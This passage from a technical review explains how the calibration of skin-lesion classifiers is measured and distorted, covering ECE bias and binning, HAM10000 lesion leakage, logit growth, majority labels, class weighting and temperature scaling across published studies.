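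A point can fall inside its bar even when the network is poorly calibrated, because a bin with few predictions has a wide bar. *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) also describes confidence bands, which surround the measured curve and show where the true curve probably lies. If a network gets 16 out of 20 lesions right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. A doctor needs this range, not the bar, to judge how bad the overconfidence might be.

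Dimitriadis and colleagues warn that their bands assume independent cases, and repeated photographs of one lesion are not independent. If the 20 images in a bin show only ten lesions, each photographed twice, and the network always gives both photographs of a lesion the same diagnosis, the standard error is nearly 13 points instead of 9. Error bars calculated as if there were 20 separate lesions will be too narrow.

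### Why a calibrated network has an ECE above zero

Chance is as likely to move a point up as down, but it tends to raise the ECE, because the ECE averages the sizes of the gaps and those in opposite directions don't cancel. In a bin of a calibrated network, the average size of the gap due to chance is about 0.8 times the standard error, or 0.07 for 20 images at 80% confidence. If the five-bin network had been perfectly calibrated, its ECE would still have averaged about 0.016 on 1,000 images, 0.04 on 200 and 0.07 on 50.

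Roelofs, Cain and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated network a million times, with 200 test images and 15 bins (*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, 2020). Its confidences followed the same distribution as a real network's. A version of the ECE that squares the gaps consistently showed a large error, although the true error was zero. They also found that this bias was worst for the best-calibrated networks, so a comparison between two well-calibrated networks may mostly reflect chance.

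In another simulation, detecting a calibration error of 2 points took more than 10,000 images, about as many as HAM10000 contains. With fewer than 500 images, only errors above 10 points were reliably detectable. The exact numbers depend on how the confidences are distributed, but a test on a few hundred images can't support a claim that a network is calibrated to within a point or two.

Researchers can reduce the bias by giving each bin the same number of images. Networks often produce many confidences close to 1, so equal-width bins put most images in the top bin and very few in the others. Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of images gave less biased estimates for all three bin-based measures they tested.

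Another remedy is to estimate the contribution of chance and subtract it. For a single bin, the expected squared gap is approximately

expected (accuracy − confidence)² = (true gap)² + a(1 − a) / n.

The last term, the squared standard error, is 0.008 for 20 images at 80%, so a calibrated bin will show a squared gap of 0.008 on average. A debiased estimator subtracts an estimate of this term from each bin's squared gap. Some of the results are negative, which lets the chance errors cancel across bins.

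Roelofs and colleagues proposed a third method, which uses as many equal-sized bins as possible without accuracy falling from one bin to the next. In simulations, it had the lowest bias for realistic, imperfectly calibrated networks, while the debiased estimator did better for perfectly calibrated ones. The choice of measure can also affect which network people use. Roelofs and colleagues chose among three ways of correcting the confidences of ten networks trained on everyday images. They got the same correction with the standard ECE as with their best estimate of the true error for three of the networks, and with their own measure for seven.

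### Choosing the bins

The number of bins can change the ECE even without sampling noise. Suppose a network classifies 500 images with a confidence of 0.81 and an accuracy of 0.84, and another 500 with a confidence of 0.89 and an accuracy of 0.86. With ten equal-width bins, all 1,000 images fall between 0.8 and 0.9. Their mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the ECE is zero. With twenty bins, the two groups fall into separate bins, each with a gap of 0.03 between confidence and accuracy, so the ECE is 0.03. Merging bins can hide miscalibration but can never increase the ECE.

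Using too many bins can also make a well-calibrated network look miscalibrated. If each image has its own bin, the accuracy in each bin can only be 0 or 1. A perfectly calibrated network with a confidence of 0.9 on every image would then have a gap of 0.1 on the 90% it got right and 0.9 on the 10% it got wrong, giving an ECE of 0.18. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the number of test images, but also depends on the network's confidences and its true calibration. *Optimizing Estimators of Squared Calibration Errors in Classification* (Gruber and Bach, 2024) describes the best choice for a particular dataset and network as an open problem.

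The diagram itself can change just as much with the number of bins. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using nine, ten and eleven bins, and got very different curves. Giving each bin the same number of forecasts did not reliably solve the problem.

One recommended method, isotonic regression, uses the data to set the bins by fitting a curve that never goes down. It sorts the predictions by stated probability and merges neighbouring groups wherever the observed frequency falls. Suppose six lesions have melanoma probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the second, fifth and sixth are melanomas. The second lesion is a melanoma but the third and fourth are not, so the method merges these three and gives them a frequency of one third. The fitted frequencies are 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 1 and 1. Each flat stretch acts as a bin, and two researchers with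 the same data will always get the same curve.

The method assumes that lesions given a higher probability of melanoma are at least as likely to be melanomas as those given a lower one. This seems reasonable for a working classifier, and Dimitriadis and colleagues note that practitioners usually dismiss a falling curve as an artefact. Six lesions are far too few for a trustworthy curve, so an isotonic diagram still needs consistency or confidence bands.

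With ordinary bins, a paper's reliability diagram may not match its ECE. Vasilev and D'yakonov, for example, drew their diagrams with ten bins but calculated the ECE with fifteen.

### The same lesion in training and test images

Better bins can't correct for a test set that is too easy. If a network was trained on one photograph of a lesion and the test set contains another, it may match the two and give the diagnosis it learned. Its accuracy will then be higher on the test images than on new patients. Its confidence may be higher too, but that confidence is justified on these images, so the network looks better calibrated than it is on new patients.

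Suppose the top bin has 600 images. Half show new lesions, on which the network has a mean confidence of 0.97 and gets 88% right. The other half show lesions from the training set, on which it has a mean confidence of 0.98 and gets 98% right. The diagram plots this bin at (0.975, 0.93), a gap of 4.5 percentage points, but the gap for new lesions is 9. Leakage of this kind is probably most harmful at high confidence, where a doctor is least likely to question the network's answer.

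Abhishek and colleagues found extensive leakage in DermaMNIST, a popular version of HAM10000 with the images shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels. Its makers had not kept photographs of the same lesion together when they divided the collection, so the training and test sets shared 641 lesions, with 886 images. The training and validation sets shared 332 lesions. The overlap with the validation set matters for calibration because researchers often use validation images to correct a network's confidences. If the network looks less overconfident on those images than it really is, the correction will be too weak.

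Researchers can avoid this problem by using HAM10000's lesion identifiers, which Abhishek and colleagues checked for errors. They used software to compare every pair of images, then inspected the 1,000 most similar pairs. They found 18 pairs in which two photographs of the same lesion had different identifiers, and concluded that further missed duplicates were highly unlikely. Dividing the images by lesion identifier therefore removes nearly all of the leakage.

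Combining collections brings back the risk of testing a model on lesions from its training set. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) runs public competitions in skin-image analysis. In earlier work, Abhishek and colleagues found 706 images shared by the training sets of its 2016, 2017 and 2018 competitions on outlining lesions. The 2016 set had only 900 images. They also cite an audit by Cassidy and colleagues that found duplicates across the ISIC diagnosis datasets from 2016 to 2020. A model trained on one year's images and tested on another's may therefore be tested partly on the same lesions.

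Researchers can also create duplicates by copying images of rare diseases to balance the classes. *An automated framework to classify skin lesions using Multi-Head Self Attention* lists 202 dermatofibromas in its HAM10000 test set, but the whole collection has only 115, so some of the test images must be copies, perhaps rotated or otherwise altered. If the researchers made the copies before splitting the images into training and test sets, the training set probably contains copies of the same lesions. In that case, the network's recognition of 99% of the test dermatofibromas would be weak evidence of how well it would recognise them in new patients.

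### A diagram and an ECE that seem to disagree

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present GLHF-Net in *Multimodal classification of skin lesions based on lightweight gated low-rank hyper-fusion network*. The network uses an image and basic patient details to estimate the probability that a lesion is malignant. They trained and tested it on HAM10000, counting melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis as malignant. They write that its reliability curve "closely tracks the ideal diagonal" and report an ECE of 0.1518.

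These two statements are hard to reconcile. The ECE averages the gaps, so it can't exceed the largest one. If the curve and the ECE use the same bins, at least one point must be 0.15 or more from the diagonal. Most of the curve could still look good. With ten bins, for example, nine points could be exactly on the diagonal if the tenth bin held 80% of the images and had a gap of 0.19, but the curve would then be accurate for only a fifth of the images.

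Chance is also an unlikely explanation. The test set had 15% of the lesions, or roughly 1,500 images. With ten bins, a calibrated network would have an average ECE of at most about 0.03 on that many images.

The curve and the ECE might also use different bins or different quantities. Wang and colleagues don't state the number of bins, or whether they grouped images by the probability of malignancy or by confidence in the predicted class. *Independent evaluation of machine learning and deep learning models*, which covers breast cancer detection, reports using ten bins of equal width, based on the probability of malignancy.

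Curves can have very different ECEs even when papers describe their appearance in similar words. *Global–local feature fusion*, on a network that classifies brain tumours, describes curves with ECEs of about 0.002 to 0.010 in almost the same words as those used for GLHF-Net's curve, but GLHF-Net's ECE is at least 15 times as high. A curve can also look worse than its ECE suggests. Panchenko (2021), in *Calibration of Classifiers*, points out that a curve may be far from the diagonal in bins with so few images that they hardly affect the ECE.

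Wang and colleagues interpret their ECE as a moderate overestimate of the risk of malignancy. The ECE has no sign, so it can't show the direction of the error, but their other results offer some support. These imply that about 20% of the test images showed malignant lesions, and that the network gave 34% of the images a probability above its decision threshold of 0.402. The average stated probability was therefore at least 0.34 × 0.402, or about 0.14. If the network had understated the risk in every bin, an ECE of 0.15 would mean an average of only about 0.04. So at least some of the error must be overestimation, assuming that the ECE is based on the probability of malignancy. The paper doesn't give the average stated probability, which would show whether overestimation dominates.

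If the expected calibration error is calculated from the network's confidence in its predicted class, the error might reflect underconfidence, because a network that overstates the risk of harmless lesions is too unsure of its "benign" answers.

Wang and colleagues attribute the overestimate to their choice of threshold and to a training loss that heavily penalises missed malignant lesions. But their printed formula, with the setting they report, gives malignant lesions a weight of 0.25 and benign ones 0.75, which would tend to lower the stated risk. The threshold determines which lesions the network flags and does not affect the probabilities.

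The paper's evidence for the threshold is stronger than its evidence for the probabilities. Among test images that scored below the 0.402 threshold, only 3.2% showed malignant lesions, a figure that comes from counting outcomes and doesn't depend on calibration. This supports using the network to sort similar lesions into higher and lower risk, but not telling a patient that a score of 0.30 means a 30% chance of cancer.

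## Why training on skin-lesion data produces overconfidence

Wang and colleagues blamed part of their network's calibration error on its training loss, one of several features of training that can push confidence above accuracy. Researchers have studied most of these features on everyday photographs, especially the very small ones in the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets, so applying the results to skin images takes some inference.

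### Why the logits keep growing

A network learns by changing its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, in small steps that lower the loss. The direction of each step depends on how the loss responds to each logit. For cross-entropy, *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) gives this gradient as

∂loss/∂zₖ = pₖ − yₖ

where pₖ is the probability the network gives to class k, and yₖ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The labelled class always has a negative gradient, because softmax can't produce a probability of exactly 1 from finite logits. So each step tends to raise the logit of the labelled class and lower the rest, even when the diagnosis is already right.

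Suppose that, for an image of a naevus, a network with three possible diagnoses outputs logits of 3 for naevus, 1 for melanoma and 0 for benign keratosis. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The gradients of the loss with respect to the logits are −0.16, 0.11 and 0.04, so training continues to widen the gaps between the logits. Doubling the logits to 6, 2 and 0 raises the confidence to 0.98 and cuts the loss from 0.17 to 0.02 without changing the predicted diagnosis. Doubling the weights in the last layer doubles all the logits, so training can easily lower the loss this way once the network classifies the training images correctly.

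Test loss can rise as the logits grow, even if no diagnosis changes. Suppose 100 new lesions each get logits of 3 for naevus, 1 for melanoma and 0 for a third class, and 84 of them are naevi and 16 are melanomas. The confidence of 0.84 matches the accuracy, and the average loss is 0.49. If the logits double, the accuracy stays at 84% but the confidence rises to 0.98. The average loss rises to 0.66, because the loss increases by 1.85 for each melanoma and falls by only 0.15 for each naevus.

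Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the weights grow without limit in a simplified case, where a linear classifier can separate all its training examples correctly and is trained with no penalty on large weights. The weights grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so their growth slows over time. If the classifier that training approaches gets even one validation example wrong, the validation loss eventually grows too.

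They also trained an ordinary image network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, or passes through the training set, and found a similar pattern.

| Epoch | Size of weights | Training error | Training loss | Validation error | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 0.1 | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 0.002 | 9.1% | 0.77 |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0% | 0.0001 | 8.92% | 1.01 |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 0.00003 | 8.9% | 1.18 |

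Over the whole run, the validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell by more than a quarter. In the last 2,000 epochs, the loss rose by 17% while the error hardly changed. The most accurate version of this network also had the highest validation loss, so a team selecting for accuracy would have chosen it.

Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs. After epoch 150, when they reduced the size of the training steps, the test loss and the expected calibration error (ECE) both rose. The entire increase in loss came from images that the network misclassified, while its loss on the other images kept falling. The network's confidence was therefore increasing for both right and wrong answers.

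*Unsupervised Temperature Scaling* (2019) reports that a skin-lesion network had high confidence both on images it classified correctly and on those it misclassified. Logits that grow during training would produce this pattern, but the result doesn't establish the cause because it describes the network only after training, not how its confidence changed along the way.

Researchers can limit overconfidence by stopping training early, but the best epoch for calibration may not be the best for accuracy. When Mukhoti and colleagues chose the epoch with the lowest validation ECE, calibration on the test images improved, but the error rate was significantly higher. Stopping at the lowest validation loss is a compromise. In *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025), Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues split the validation loss into a calibration part and a part that measures how well the network separates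 the classes. The two parts reached their minima at different epochs, so the epoch with the lowest total loss was best for neither.

### The 2017 experiments on network design

Guo and colleagues looked for features of modern networks associated with poor calibration. Most of their experiments used ResNets, whose shortcut connections make very deep networks trainable. On CIFAR-100, they varied the number of layers while keeping 64 filters (pattern detectors) per layer, then varied the number of filters in a 14-layer network. The ECE grew substantially as they added layers or filters, although even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated.

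They also found that batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to keep training stable, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated, whether they trained with large or small steps. In a 110-layer network, increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, continued to improve calibration well beyond the amount that gave the best accuracy. This fits the logit explanation, since weight decay limits how large the weights can grow.

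Their measurements on trained networks show how large the differences were. "Birds" is a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, and "Cars" is a collection of photographs of 196 types of car.

| Images | Network | Error rate | ECE | ECE as share of error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 5 layers | 44.9% | 4.9% | 11% |
| CIFAR-100 | 110 layers | 27.8% | 16.5% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 layers | 15.6% | 3.0% | 19% |
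| CIFAR-10 | 110 layers | 6.2% | 4.6% | 74% |
| Birds | 50 layers, fine-tuned | 22.5% | 9.2% | 41% |
| Cars | 50 layers, fine-tuned | 14.3% | 4.3% | 30% |

The last column gives the ECE as a fraction of the error rate, which is the highest ECE an overconfident network can have. A network would reach that maximum if it gave every answer a confidence of 1. The 110-layer network's ECE of 4.6% on CIFAR-10 is about three quarters of its maximum. The ECE of an accurate skin-lesion network should also be compared with its error rate, because a network that is right 92% of the time can't be overconfident by more than 8 percentage points on average.

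Guo and colleagues also followed a 110-layer network during training on CIFAR-100. In the later epochs, its test loss rose while its test error fell from 29% to 27%. They concluded that the gain in accuracy came with less reliable probabilities. But they wrote that they could not claim the design features caused overconfidence, and their results describe networks from 2015 to 2017. Newer designs don't always follow the pattern, and some are underconfident.

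Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) argue in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* that a network doesn't have to be large to be overconfident. They studied logistic regression, in effect a single-layer network with two classes. They assumed that the true probabilities exactly fit the model's form and that training examples far outnumbered weights. Even so, they proved that the fitted model is overconfident at every confidence level above one half. In a simulation with 2,000 examples and 100 weights, the reliability curve lay below the diagonal throughout.

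Any finite sample contains chance patterns as well as real ones, and the model fits both. This makes its weights too large and slightly wrong in direction, so its confidence on new cases is too high. Bai and colleagues found that the gap between confidence and accuracy is roughly proportional to the number of weights divided by the number of examples. Their proof assumes normally distributed inputs and no penalty on large weights. They also constructed a different model that is underconfident at some confidence levels, so learning from data doesn't always produce overconfidence. Their proportionality result suggests that a shortage of data can cause overconfidence by itself, and large networks make the shortage worse.

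### Small collections and large pretrained networks

Skin-lesion collections are small for training these networks. *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) reports that 5,403 of the 7,470 distinct lesions in HAM10000 are naevi. With one image per lesion and 80% of the lesions used for training, a network has about 1,650 images to learn the other six diagnoses from.

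A standard 50-layer ResNet summarises each image in 2,048 numbers. Its last layer uses 14,336 weights to turn these into seven logits, and the whole network has more than 20 million weights. A network this large is far outside the range that Bai and colleagues analysed, where examples outnumber weights, and closer to the case that Soudry and colleagues studied, where the model can classify every training image correctly and its weights then continue to grow in magnitude. With enough epochs of fine-tuning, it can probably fit nearly all the training images, including any with a wrong diagnosis.

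The Birds and Cars networks in the 2017 experiments are the nearest comparison to skin-lesion classifiers. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on 5,994 bird images and 8,041 car images, about as many as HAM10000 provides. The resulting ECEs of 9.2% and 4.3% show that networks can be substantially miscalibrated after fine-tuning on this many images. But the bird and car datasets are fairly balanced, with only 30 to 40 training images per class, whereas HAM10000 has thousands of naevi and very few dermatofibromas. The experiment also didn't vary training length or dataset size, so it can't show how much either contributed to the miscalibration.

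Researchers usually flip, rotate or recolour the training images at random, so the network rarely trains on exactly the same image twice and the images are harder to memorise. This probably slows the growth in confidence but does not prevent it. Guo and colleagues altered their training images this way in the weight-decay experiment, and the 110-layer network was still badly calibrated when the weight decay was low.

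*LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) offers some indirect evidence from HAM10000. It describes groups of networks that classify each lesion by averaging their probabilities. The groups were slightly overconfident, and with the paper's main method, calibration error fell as the group grew. This fits the small-data explanation, because averaging would cancel out some chance patterns if each network had learned different ones. However, the researchers split the data by image rather than by lesion, so images of the same lesion could appear in both the training and test sets. Overconfidence on new lesions may therefore be greater than they measured.

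A more direct test would be to train the same network on increasing fractions of HAM10000, split by lesion, and record its test loss and ECE after each epoch. Until someone does this, the idea that long fine-tuning on a small collection makes skin-lesion networks overconfident is a reasonable inference from results on other kinds of images.

### Labels that leave no room for doubt

A label normally gives a probability of 1 to the recorded diagnosis and 0 to everything else, a format called one-hot. Suppose ten dermatologists examine an image, and seven call it a naevus and three a melanoma. If the dataset records only the majority opinion, the loss for that image is −log q, where q is the network's predicted probability of naevus, and the loss keeps falling until q = 1. If the label kept the vote shares, the loss would be −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.7.

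However, one-hot labels don't always remove uncertainty. Suppose 100 lesions look like this one, and a different dermatologist labels each. About 70 will be labelled naevus and 30 melanoma, so a network that can't tell them apart does best by assigning naevus a probability of 0.7. The uncertainty is lost if a majority vote labels all 100 as naevi, or if the network is large enough to memorise each image's label.

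Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, demonstrated the effect of majority labels with artificial data. One of their three groups of examples had a true split of 70% to 30%, but every example in it carried the majority label. They adjusted the trained network's confidence with temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number. This reduced the ECE from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against the majority labels, but raised it from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against labels drawn from the true split. A reliability diagram drawn with majority labels would have shown an improvement even though the probabilities had become worse.

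Another experiment used CIFAR-10 photographs, each labelled by about 51 people. After an adjustment based on majority labels, the ECE measured against people's votes was 4.29%. Using all the votes reduced it to 1.51%, and using a single randomly chosen vote per photograph did almost as well, at 1.53%. So the higher error seems to come from taking the majority vote, at least for an adjustment with one parameter, which can't memorise individual labels.

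Tao and colleagues repeated the comparison on skin images, using simulated dermatologists because no public dataset includes individual votes for those images. They used ISIC 2019, which has about 25,000 images in eight classes, and DermaMNIST, a version of HAM10000 with smaller images. In the ISIC simulation, the simulated dermatologists recognised 73% of melanomas and called 14% naevi.

| ECE against simulated votes | ISIC 2019 | DermaMNIST |
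|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 25.9% | 34.6% |
| Temperature scaling with majority labels | 18.7% | 22.3% |
| Temperature scaling with votes | 9.8% | 5.1% |

The simulation probably explains much of the size of these errors. The simulated dermatologists agreed with the recorded diagnosis about 75% of the time on ISIC 2019 and 65% on DermaMNIST, so a network that always gave the recorded diagnosis with complete confidence would have ECEs of about 25% and 35%, even if every recorded diagnosis was correct. The simulated disagreement also depended only on the diagnosis, so it was as high for a textbook melanoma as for a puzzling one. The experiment supports the direction of the effect on skin images, but it can't show its size.

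These tests adjusted networks that had already finished training. Koller, Kauermann and Zhu (2022), in *Going Beyond One-Hot Encoding in Classification*, instead changed the training labels, using satellite images of urban areas that ten experts had each classified. They trained a network once on the majority labels and once on the distribution of votes. The network trained on the distribution of votes was better calibrated and generalised better to new images. This is good evidence that one-hot majority labels can cause overconfidence, although satellite images are very different from images of skin lesions.

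A further objection to training on dermatologists' votes about skin lesions is that the votes can be wrong. If three out of ten dermatologists see melanoma in an image, the chance that a pathologist will find melanoma could be well above or below 30%. A network trained to match the votes would predict what dermatologists think, but a doctor considering a biopsy would rather know what the biopsy is likely to show. Pathology labels are closer to what the doctor wants to know, although the German study of suspicious lesions found that pathologists often disagree too.

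A HAM10000 label is not necessarily doubtful because it lacks a biopsy, since the compilers accepted other evidence only for benign lesions. They also left out cases with ambiguous pathology, which may have hidden more doubt than the one-hot format does.

### Class weighting

Researchers often count mistakes on rare diagnoses more heavily, as Pathirana and colleagues did. *Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Knowledge Distillation for Skin Lesion Classification* (2025) uses a typical scheme that weights each class in inverse proportion to its number of training images. These weights change the loss, and therefore the probabilities the network learns to output.

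Take a group of lesions that look alike, and let p(y|x) be the share of them with diagnosis y. If the network gives that diagnosis the probability q_y and the class has weight w_y, the average loss is

−Σ w_y · p(y|x) · log q_y.

Raising q_y slightly lowers the loss at the rate w_y · p(y|x) / q_y. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so an increase for one class means a decrease for another. At the minimum no such exchange can lower the loss, so the rate must be the same for every class. That makes q_y proportional to w_y · p(y|x), or

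q_y = w_y · p(y|x) / Σⱼ wⱼ · p(j|x).

HAM10000 has about six naevi for every melanoma, so the scheme gives melanoma six times the weight of naevus. For the earlier example of 20 melanomas among 100 similar lesions, the formula gives the melanoma probability of 60%:

6 × 0.2 / (6 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8) = 1.2 / 2.0 = 0.6.

The distortion is greater for rarer diagnoses. Dermatofibroma would have about 58 times the weight of naevus, so a lesion with a true 1% chance of being dermatofibroma would get a predicted probability of 37%.

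This bias differs from the general overconfidence that growing logits produce. The table shows how each changes correct probabilities in a choice between melanoma and naevus.

| True chance of melanoma | Stated with a class weight of 6 | Stated with doubled logits |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 24% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 60% | 6% |
| 50% | 86% | 50% |
| 80% | 96% | 94% |

Class weighting overstates the risk of melanoma at every level, so the whole melanoma curve in a class-wise reliability diagram would lie below the diagonal. This error leads to unnecessary biopsies. Doubling the logits makes low risks lower and high risks higher, so the curve would cross the diagonal. This can cause a doctor to miss a melanoma because its predicted risk is very low.

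Weighting can make a network underconfident in some of its top answers and overconfident in others. When the true chance of melanoma is 5%, the weighted network predicts naevus with 76% confidence and is right 95% of the time. When the chance is 20%, it predicts melanoma with 60% confidence but is right only 20% of the time. A confidence diagram that mixes these cases could show very little error overall.

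A class weight of 6 adds about 1.8 to every image's melanoma logit relative to its naevus logit, whereas overconfidence scales up all the logits. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, so it is the wrong way to undo the effect of class weights.

Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, tested the two-class version of the formula on 112,120 chest X-rays, fewer than 2% of which were labeled pneumonia. They trained networks with equal weights and with pneumonia counting 9 or 99 times as much as its absence. Only the equally weighted networks gave calibrated probabilities. The other networks' calibration curves closely followed the formula, and reversing the formula restored calibration. At a weight of 99, the formula predicts that a network will output a probability of 67% when the true chance is 2%.

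These results come from unusually favourable conditions. Each probability was averaged over 80 networks, which the researchers acknowledge probably reduced ordinary overconfidence. A single network trained on a small skin collection may follow the formula less closely. Once it gives every training label a probability near 1, its loss is close to zero whatever the class weights are, so the weights have little further effect on training. The formula describes a network that has learned the true frequencies, so the 60% in the melanoma example is a prediction that still needs testing on skin images.

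The size of the shift also depends on the weighting scheme. *Analysis of skin lesion images with deep learning* (2021) uses a milder formula, whose weights level off for large classes. Applied to the HAM10000 counts, it would give melanoma only about 1.5 times the weight of naevus, so a true melanoma probability of 20% would become 27%. Readers cannot estimate the bias if a paper mentions "class weighting" without giving the weights.

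Other ways of handling rare classes have much the same effect. *Addressing the Real-world Class Imbalance Problem in Dermatology* (2020) lists several, including showing images of rare classes more often during training. Caplin and colleagues note that such resampling distorts probabilities in the same way as weighting. Applying both resampling and weighting in full to HAM10000 would in effect give melanoma a weight of 36, which would turn a true 20% probability of melanoma into a predicted 90%.

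Another method divides a trained network's probabilities by each class's share of the training images. *Analysis of skin lesion images with deep learning* describes the results as the actual probabilities of each class, but they would be so only in a population where every diagnosis was equally common, with as many dermatofibromas as naevi.

Class weighting can still be useful. With a weight of 6 on melanoma, the network classifies a lesion as melanoma instead of naevus whenever the true chance of melanoma is above one in seven. Many doctors would want to examine such a lesion closely, so the classification can be a sensible prompt for action even though the percentage beside it is wrong.

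## How large the gap is on images like the training data

In several studies that tested networks on skin images from the same collection as the training images, most ECEs before any correction were between 0.02 and 0.08, or 2 to 8 percentage points. Some recent networks trained on HAM10000 were underconfident rather than overconfident.

### Newer networks on photographs and on medical images

Guo and colleagues found overconfidence in networks from 2015 to 2017. In 2021, Minderer and colleagues reported that newer designs were both more accurate and better calibrated, which suggested that better designs alone might solve the problem. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner tested this idea on six networks, first with everyday photographs from ImageNet and then with medical images.

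Three of the networks were recent (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) and three were older (ResNet, Swin Transformer and Vision Transformer). ResNet and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors across the image. The other four are transformers, which cut the image into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another.

On ImageNet, ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of photographs correctly and had an ECE of 0.094. The older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but its ECE was 0.038. Reliability diagrams showed that the recent networks were underconfident. If ConvNeXt was underconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 77%, 9 points below its accuracy.

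These networks were no longer overconfident on ImageNet, but ConvNeXt had a larger error, from underconfidence. Hekler and colleagues suggest that underconfidence may be an advantage in medicine, but that depends on the diagnosis. If a network's "melanoma" answers have a confidence of 0.6 and are right 80% of the time, those scores understate the risk of cancer.

The researchers also degraded the photographs in 19 ways, such as blurring and compression, at five levels of severity. The older networks became less accurate and more overconfident. The recent ones lost accuracy too, but their ECE fell. Degrading an image tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, so it moved these underconfident networks closer to the diagonal.

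Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet, ConvNeXt, Vision Transformer and BEiT on four medical collections: 780 breast ultrasound images, HAM10000, about 109,000 retinal scans, and more than 5,000 chest X-rays of children. On all four, the convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers. ConvNeXt had a lower ECE than the Vision Transformer on these images, although its ECE on ImageNet was more than twice the Vision Transformer's.

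For HAM10000, the paper plots the ECEs without listing their values and has no reliability diagram, so it doesn't show whether the networks were overconfident or underconfident. The researchers also used the standard DermaMNIST split, in which the training and test sets share many lesions. All four networks had this advantage, so the comparison between them may still hold, but their calibration errors on new lesions are probably larger.

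They then damaged the HAM10000 test images in 15 ways, again at five levels of severity. Some changes were general, such as noise, blur and altered brightness. Others imitated problems in dermatoscopic images, such as black corners or characters printed over the picture. This time the ECE rose with the classification error for all four networks. BEiT's accuracy and calibration deteriorated least, but ConvNeXt remained the most accurate and had the lowest ECE.

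If the networks had been clearly underconfident on undamaged skin images, mild damage should have reduced their ECE, as it did on ImageNet. It raised their ECE instead, so they were probably close to calibrated or already overconfident, though only a reliability diagram could confirm this.

Hekler and colleagues think the recent networks handled degraded photographs well because they were pretrained extensively on similar images, not because of their design. They did not vary pretraining and design separately, so this remains a hypothesis. Their results do show that a network's calibration on ImageNet poorly predicts its calibration on skin images.

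### Similar errors in opposite directions

Overconfidence still occurs in recent skin-lesion classifiers. Pathirana and colleagues tested their 2026 network, which combines a Swin Transformer with patient details, on 2,014 HAM10000 images. They kept all images of a lesion on the same side of the split. Before correction, the network's ECE was 0.0518 with 15 equal-width bins.

Temperature scaling gave a temperature of 2.5. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, so the network had been overconfident. In a choice between two diagnoses, this temperature lowers a probability of 99% to 86%.

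An ECE of 5 points is large for a network that was wrong on only 150 images, or 7.4%. It is 70% of the largest ECE an overconfident network with that error rate could have. If the network was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was 97.7%, which implies about 46 mistakes.

Pınar, Yağın and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis*, compared six networks on HAM10000. They divided the lesions into five groups, or folds, and tested each network on each fold after training it on the other four. They fitted the temperatures on separate images from the training folds. The table shows averages over the five folds.

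| Network | Accuracy | ECE before correction | Temperature | ECE after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 77.0% | 0.077 | 0.757 | 0.027 |
| Vision Transformer | 73.2% | 0.060 | 0.874 | 0.035 |
| Swin-T | 72.6% | 0.052 | 0.848 | 0.028 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 71.5% | 0.051 | 0.967 | 0.038 |
| ResNet-50 | 70.9% | 0.049 | 0.812 | 0.027 |
| DenseNet-121 | 72.6% | 0.041 | 0.855 | 0.028 |

The temperatures that Pınar and colleagues report indicate that all six networks were underconfident before correction, although the paper describes them as overconfident. Every temperature is below 1, which raises confidence, and this reduced every network's ECE. If the networks had been overconfident, raising their confidence would have made their calibration worse.

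Their Swin Transformer had an ECE of 0.0519, almost the same as the 0.0518 that Pathirana and colleagues measured. The two networks had similar designs and were tested on the same collection, but one was underconfident and the other overconfident.

The training methods probably explain much of the difference. Pınar and colleagues used label smoothing, which replaces the ones and zeros in the labels with less extreme numbers, and a focal loss, which gives less weight to images the network already classifies confidently. Both lower confidence. Pathirana and colleagues used a class-weighted cross-entropy, which still favors larger logits. The studies also differ in other ways, including the patient details and accuracy (93% against 73%), so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

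In the submitted version of their paper, Pınar and colleagues reported a temperature of 1.83, a sign of overconfidence, and an accuracy of 91.8% for one network. For the published version, they gave every network the same image size and pretraining data, and cut the number of candidate networks from twelve to six. The accuracy fell and the temperatures dropped below 1, a sign of underconfidence, although the images came from the same collection.

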